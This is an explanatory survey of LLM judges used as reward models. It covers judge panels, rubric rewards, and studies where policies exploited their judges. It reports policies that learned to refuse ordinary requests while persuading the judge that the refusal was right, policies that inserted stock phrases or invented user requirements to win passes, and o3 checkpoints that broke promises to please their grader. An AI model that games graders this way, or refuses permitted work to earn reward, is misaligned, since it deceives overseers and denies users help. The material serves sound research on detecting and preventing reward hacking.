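The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items. Its best member scored 71.8% and its average member about 67.5%, so a panel is useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best. On three other sets, including RewardBench, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of the verdicts counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the votes were no more independent on RewardBench, which has clearer labels.

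Choosing judges from different model families helped little. Errors were only slightly more similar within a family than across families, and the two judges with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from different families. A panel of the best judge from each family was equivalent to 1.9 independent votes. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely improved the result.

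Other tests of panels give similar results. In SAGE, a panel of three strong models had an instability rate of 0.245 on the hard set, compared with 0.250 for its best member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found no panel that clearly beat its best member. With stronger LLM judges, the median verdict repeated 82 of 83 confident errors by a decision model.

Having judges debate can be worse than having them vote. When Feng and colleagues had several copies of Qwen3-4B debate, the instability rate on the hard set rose from 0.386 to 0.651. A larger Qwen3 model improved on the hard set but got worse on the easy one.

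Panels are more useful against self-preference, which is why Ansari and colleagues recommend judges from several families. In a panel of eight, one judge's bias of 1.22 places moves its own answer's average rank by only about 0.15 places. Leaving out the judge that wrote the answer removes this remaining effect. Neither step helps when all the judges make the same error. In that case, human labels may add more than further models do, since Kohli estimates that panels of people provide about twice as many independent votes as the nine LLMs did.

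## What the choice of judge does to a model trained on its verdicts

A model trained on a judge's verdicts tends to produce more of whatever kind of answer the judge overrates. When the judge only ranks finished models, a shared mistake or a bias toward long answers distorts the ranking but doesn't change the models.

### How verdicts enter training

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, was an early use of model verdicts in safety training. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests using a short list of written principles, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers using the same principles. Anthropic trained a reward model on these harmlessness verdicts and on human helpfulness verdicts, and the reward model supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People wrote the principles but did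 not have to label individual answers as harmful.

UltraFeedback, a dataset from 2023, has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, which GPT-4 scored for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Developers turned the scores into pairs of better and worse responses and trained small open models on them with DPO. GPT-4 had finished judging before this training began, which limited the harm its errors could do. The models could pick up any bias in the labels, but training could not reward them for finding new kinds of answer that GPT-4 would overrate.

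Judges also filter training data. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that puts users' wishes first, so they had a grader model keep only the examples that ended in the action users preferred. When such a filter misses a bad example, the policy is trained to imitate it.

In reinforcement learning, the judge scores whatever the policy currently writes. For open-ended tasks, many developers now use rubric-based rewards, in which each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) names several such methods, including Rubrics as Rewards and one that extracts a checklist from each instruction. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

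R = [ Σ w_k · g_k (over positive weights) + Σ |w_k| · (1 − g_k) (over negative weights) ] / Σ |w_k|

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for warning about an interaction and −2 for recommending a needless test. A response that names the drug, omits the warning and recommends no test earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the judge wrongly decides that a vague remark about safety counts as the warning, the response earns 1.0, and the policy has no reason to write the real one.

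Rubric rewards improve policies. Every method of generating rubrics tested in *RubricArmor* (2026) raised the scores of three small models on BiGGen-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. Rubric rewards can also be cheap. In a small demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps, although the average score rose for three passes through the data and then declined.

### Why a small error can grow

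*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

score = true quality + B + ε

where B is the judge's bias and ε is random noise. Reward hacking happens when training raises B instead of true quality. Noise mostly averages out over many verdicts, so it slows learning without steering it.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in rewards and found that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. If a judge randomly passes a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and fails a share ρ⁻ of right ones, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

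J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With both shares at 20%, J is 0.6, and right answers still earn more than wrong ones on average. In one cited study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths test after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Tolerance varies between models, though, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%.

An error that the policy can trigger reliably is far more dangerous. Suppose a policy solves 60% of a set of maths problems, and the judge grades every answer correctly, except that it passes any answer containing a certain stock phrase. Initially, the policy uses the phrase in one answer in 1,000, and those answers are all wrong, so the judge is 99.9% accurate.

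In a GRPO group of eight answers to the same problem, four might be right, three wrong, and one wrong but containing a phrase that leads the judge to pass it. The judge then passes five answers, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each passed answer gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each failed answer about −1.29. The answer with the phrase gets +0.77 while the other seven average −0.11, so training makes the phrase more likely.

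A simple model shows where this leads. Each round of training multiplies the odds that the policy uses the phrase by

e^(η(c − q))

where c is the chance that an answer with the phrase passes, q is the chance that an ordinary answer passes, and η is the speed of learning. Here c is 1 and q is 0.6. With η = 0.5, the odds grow by about 22% per round. The table assumes that the policy's skill at ordinary answers stays the same.

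| Round | Answers with the phrase | Judge's pass rate | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| 20 | 5.2% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| 30 | 28.8% | 71.5% | 42.7% |
| 40 | 74.9% | 90.0% | 15.1% |
| 60 | 99.4% | 99.8% | 0.4% |

The judge's pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the run was succeeding. If the phrase worked only half the time, c would be 0.5, less than q, and the policy would gradually stop using it. The policy also adopts the phrase faster when the tasks are harder. If the policy could already solve 90% of the problems, the phrase would take about 140 rounds to reach half of the answers, compared with 35 here.

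Gupta and Joshi describe controlled experiments with similar outcomes. When the checker in an arithmetic task passed any answer containing a particular word, the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. A flaw that worked only half the time did not cause this damage. Real judges have failed in the same way. One policy learned to fill 94% of its outputs with a single stock phrase that its LLM judge accepted. With another judge, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on maths problems. Some runs may not have collapsed because a policy can only learn a trick that it happens to try.

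### The March 2026 study of reasoning judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring train better policies than judges that don't. They used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, at its highest reasoning effort, as the gold standard. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale of 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores.

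The non-reasoning judges learned by SFT to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned by SFT to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81

where s is the gold score and ŝ the judge's. A score that is off by 3 earns about 0.89, and an invalid one earns −1. This second stage mainly taught the judges to keep to the output format.

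Liu and colleagues measured judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 separate responses using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and can count near misses as partial agreement. Fine-tuning raised the non-reasoning Qwen3-14B's score from 41.7 to 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement. After fine-tuning, reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed little on this test.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. Most policies earned nearly the maximum score from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b on 1,000 held-out prompts varied much more.

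| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policy's score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained by RL alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
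| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict how well the policies trained on its verdicts would do. The non-reasoning 14B judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than the reasoning 4B judge did, yet its policies lost the gains they had made. Three judges had agreement of about 86, but their policies fared quite differently. A larger non-reasoning judge raised peak performance and delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and neither did penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point. The smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7B, was also too weak, and its policies declined after an initial gain.

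The policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapidly. The Llama policy trained with the 4B judge made its rapid gains by learning to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, and to add text persuading the judge that the refusal was correct. Liu and colleagues found this in all 100 outputs they inspected. Even with warnings about such tricks in its prompt, gpt-oss-120b gave these outputs high scores.

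The trick also worked on an outside benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's responses with a fixed baseline's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compares pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3's 92.4% and 86.8%. This policy used a related trick, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat requirements the policy had made up as the user's own. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did worse on this benchmark.

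Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are much more effective at producing policies that gpt-oss-120b rates highly, and that this depends on access to gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. But at least some of those ratings came from fooling gpt-oss-120b. A judge that copies another model's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so a trick that works on the judge is more likely to work on that model too. This would explain why judges trained by RL alone, despite similar agreement, produced policies that only those judges rated highly. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, but OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so a judge from another developer would have been a stronger test.

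Fine-tuned critics supplied all the rewards in the main comparison. An untuned Qwen3-4B with reasoning, used as the training judge, produced only limited improvement as scored by gpt-oss-120b. The study did not train a policy with a frontier judge, so it can't show whether such a judge would have resisted the trick for longer.

### Other experiments that change only the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with rubric rewards, using either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded responses against the same rubrics. On responses the model produced before this training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited the response in about 10%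 of its verdicts.

During training, Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the criteria that the policy's own judge newly marked as satisfied, and counted how many of them all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used as the reward | Medicine, rejected new credits | Science, rejected new credits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

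The share of wrong credits was already higher than the 10% error rate suggests, because the policy's new credits come partly from the judge's mistakes. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the medical policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. Wrong credits rose in the same way for 14B and 32B policies trained with GPT-4o-mini. The open model was the better judge here, but GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap proprietary model, not a frontier one.

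Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. The judges credited responses that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the responses never stated, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion asked for.

The stronger judge could not fix a gap in the rubrics, which mostly rewarded the presence of content. A judge could apply them perfectly and still reward a worse response. Training made the responses more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original.

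*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges on the same rubrics: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b. The model trained on their verdicts, Qwen3-4B-Base, started at 0.257 on HealthBench and finished between 0.296 and 0.339 depending on the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, its final scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406. The GPQA result is better evidence that the choice of judge matters, because GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, but the GPQA range amounts to about six questions on a test of about 99.

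Training with some of the judges made the policy's responses much longer. After training with gpt-oss-120b, 97% of responses reached the 4,000-character cap, compared with 76% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16% for Gemini and 4% before training. A length penalty more than halved the average length of the GPT-4o-mini policy's responses without lowering its score. The judge that held up best in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment thus had a serious weakness in this one.

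A policy trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores reached 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 reached by training on each judge alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of responses with the largest disagreement between the two judges raised the result to 0.347. The best combination, which also gave more weight to confident verdicts, reached 0.364 on HealthBench. Its lead on GPQA Diamond, 0.412 to 0.406, amounts to less than one question.

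There is little evidence on using a large proprietary judge as the reward. *QUBRIC* (2026) varied the judge while keeping the policy and rubrics fixed, and found a 32B judge competitive with both Qwen3-235B and a version of Claude Sonnet. The Sonnet judge rewarded longer responses, so more of the policy's outputs hit the length limit. *QUBRIC* suggests that a judge's usefulness depends on how reliably it applies a rubric and separates good responses from bad ones, not on its general capability.

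### Does benchmark accuracy predict a judge's value as a reward?

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policy trained with the most accurate judge performed worst. Most of the judges are probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate the probability that a response meets a criterion. The model stays unchanged and generates no text. GPT-4o labeled the probes' training data and also graded the final policies. Accuracy below is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

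| Judge used as the reward | Macro-F1 on fixed responses | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B, writing its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The policy scored 0.232 before training. Xie and colleagues suspect that the larger probes gave nearly all of the policy's responses very high scores, which left GRPO little variation to learn from. A judge can correctly identify which criteria a response meets and still be of little use for training if it rarely scores one attempt differently from another.

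The 1.7B probe also used 2.3 hours of judging time, against 25 for the 8B model, which wrote out its verdicts. The probe's training labels cost about $2.43. GPT-4o supplied both those labels and the final grades, which gave the probe an advantage over the untuned 8B judge. But in blind comparisons, people preferred the probe-trained policy to the original 72 times out of 100, so the improvement was not limited to GPT-4o's grades.

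*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that two judges with nearly the same accuracy could have opposite effects on the model they train. RRM-32B, a fine-tuned critic, scored 88.5% on pairs from RewardBench 2, and untuned Qwen3-14B scored 87.9%. They were just as close on two other benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train Qwen3-8B on real users' prompts. The trained model's reward rose in both cases, but its average score on outside tests collapsed with RRM-32B and improved with Qwen3-14B.

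They trace the difference to the judges' reasons. In one example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly, and the judge correctly picks the more sympathetic response but gives its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to add bullet points. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro rated RRM-32B's reasons as missing the point in 36.7% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B's in 20.1%.

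Lai and colleagues then trained Qwen3 judges in two ways. One used the ordinary reward for a correct verdict, and the other also required the judge's reasons to match reference reasons written by Gemini 3 Pro. The last column shows the policy's average score on eight tests, including maths, coding and general chat. Before training, the average was 53.9.

| Judge used as the reward | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Right verdict for the right reason | Policy's average |
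|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 82.7% | 62.4% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 89.2% | 66.1% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 89.8% | 70.3% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untuned | 87.9% | 70.2% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 88.1% | 62.5% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 92.0% | 78.5% | 61.7 |

Training the 8B judge on verdicts raised its accuracy by 6.5 points but did not improve the policy. This matters for the newer critics because many were trained with a reward that checks only the verdict. Adding a check on the judge's reasons improved the policy by about two points at both sizes.

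Lai and colleagues report that accuracy correlates with the policy's final score at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for the stricter measure. This gap depends heavily on RRM-32B. Among the six judges in the table, accuracy correlates with the policy's average at 0.65 to 0.81, and the stricter measure at 0.81 to 0.92. Accuracy was therefore somewhat informative among similar judges but did not predict the collapse. The stricter measure also relies on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them.

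Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 is a good predictor of how well a judge picks the best of several finished responses, while for reinforcement learning a good score is necessary but not sufficient. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to one reason. Benchmarks contain responses from other models, but in training a judge scores only the policy's own responses, which may be quite different. Comparing judges on a sample of the policy's responses would bring the test closer to training, although the sample could not include responses the policy has yet to learn.

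### Models that learn to side with their grader

A policy can exploit a judge without having any concept of one, as in the stock-phrase example. A more capable model may form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them, which Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards the behaviour the developers want, so they gave models false beliefs under which the two conflict.

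Researchers took checkpoints, saved versions of a model, from early to late in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only these preferences, not how models behave.

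In one test, the model is asked to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then given a coding task that tempts it to break the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Behaviour changed much less over the run when the conflict did not involve the grader. But on two of the four main tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

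A separate experiment used a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted the cheating model's choice of code style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same training increased the shift in Kimi K2.5 only from 2 to 15 points.

The o3 result comes from one run of one model family. The fine-tuning could also have had side effects, though Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations for the trend and found that none fit. More importantly, they varied what the model believed about its grader, not which grader trained it, so the study provides no evidence on whether training with a fine-tuned critic leads to more or less reward-seeking than training with a frontier judge.

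A more accurate judge would still help, because pleasing it would conflict less often with what the developers want. But a reward-seeking policy and a well-intentioned one earn the same reward whenever the judge is right, so developers can't tell them apart even from a perfect record of verdicts. Changing the judge for the final audit may not solve this either, since the model can treat the auditor as another grader. In some of the transcripts, a model that recognised the test chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that.

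### Open critics and frontier judges in safety work

Training needs far more verdicts than an audit, so auditors can spend more on each one. In their benchmark, Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to check judges' reasons, but they found it far too expensive to call throughout training. For training they used gpt-oss-120b, whose decisions agreed with Gemini's at an F1 of 84 to 91%. Mahmoud and colleagues also used their three frontier judges only for evaluation.

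A safety team can freeze an open judge and use it on both this year's model and last year's. The main results in *QUBRIC*, by contrast, came from Claude Sonnet 4, a proprietary judge that Anthropic has since retired, and the paper's later analyses use Sonnet 4.6. But a frozen judge's weaknesses stay the same throughout training, so the policy can learn to exploit them, and the critic may need retraining anyway to judge newer generators.

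Open weights also allow closer inspection. Xie and colleagues' probes read a judge's activations, which hosted services rarely expose. Researchers can search an open judge for weaknesses before using it as a reward, but so can anyone else with the weights. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used judges' output probabilities to find short strings that win undeserved passes. These strings raised the rate of false passes above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, though strings that a policy might realistically produce were much less effective.

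Frontier judges seem to notice more. Lai and colleagues tested models on HelpSteer3, a set of response pairs with human explanations. All the models had similar accuracy, between about 73% and 80%, but they differed in how often their reasons for correct verdicts missed the point. The rate was 11.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning, 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, 37.9% for gpt-oss-120b, and between 32.9% and 59.0% for the specialised critics. This is a strong argument for using a frontier judge in an audit that depends on the judge's explanation of what went wrong.

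A developer's strongest available judge is often its own model, which may share the mistakes of the model being trained and favour its style. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, one model probes the target in simulated conversations and another scores the transcripts. The user chooses both, so a laboratory can easily use one of its models to audit a closely related one.

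A judge from another model family provides a partial check on the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes that the training judge and a stronger judge from a different family both grade the policy on new kinds of prompts every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the other's stall, the policy has probably started to exploit the training judge. A constant bias in either judge does not affect this comparison, because it shifts all of that judge's scores equally and leaves the trend unchanged. The check fails when the same exploit works on both judges, as it did on gpt-oss-120b and its fine-tuned copies.

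Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be detected without a second judge. They compared how likely the policy was to write certain responses with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference shrank as long as training taught the policy what the rubric requires. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the difference stopped shrinking midway through training, at about the point where the frontier panel's scores peaked. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising after that point.

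A judge that reads only transcripts, whether open or proprietary, cannot see what a model does not write down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Neither the prompts nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned grading.
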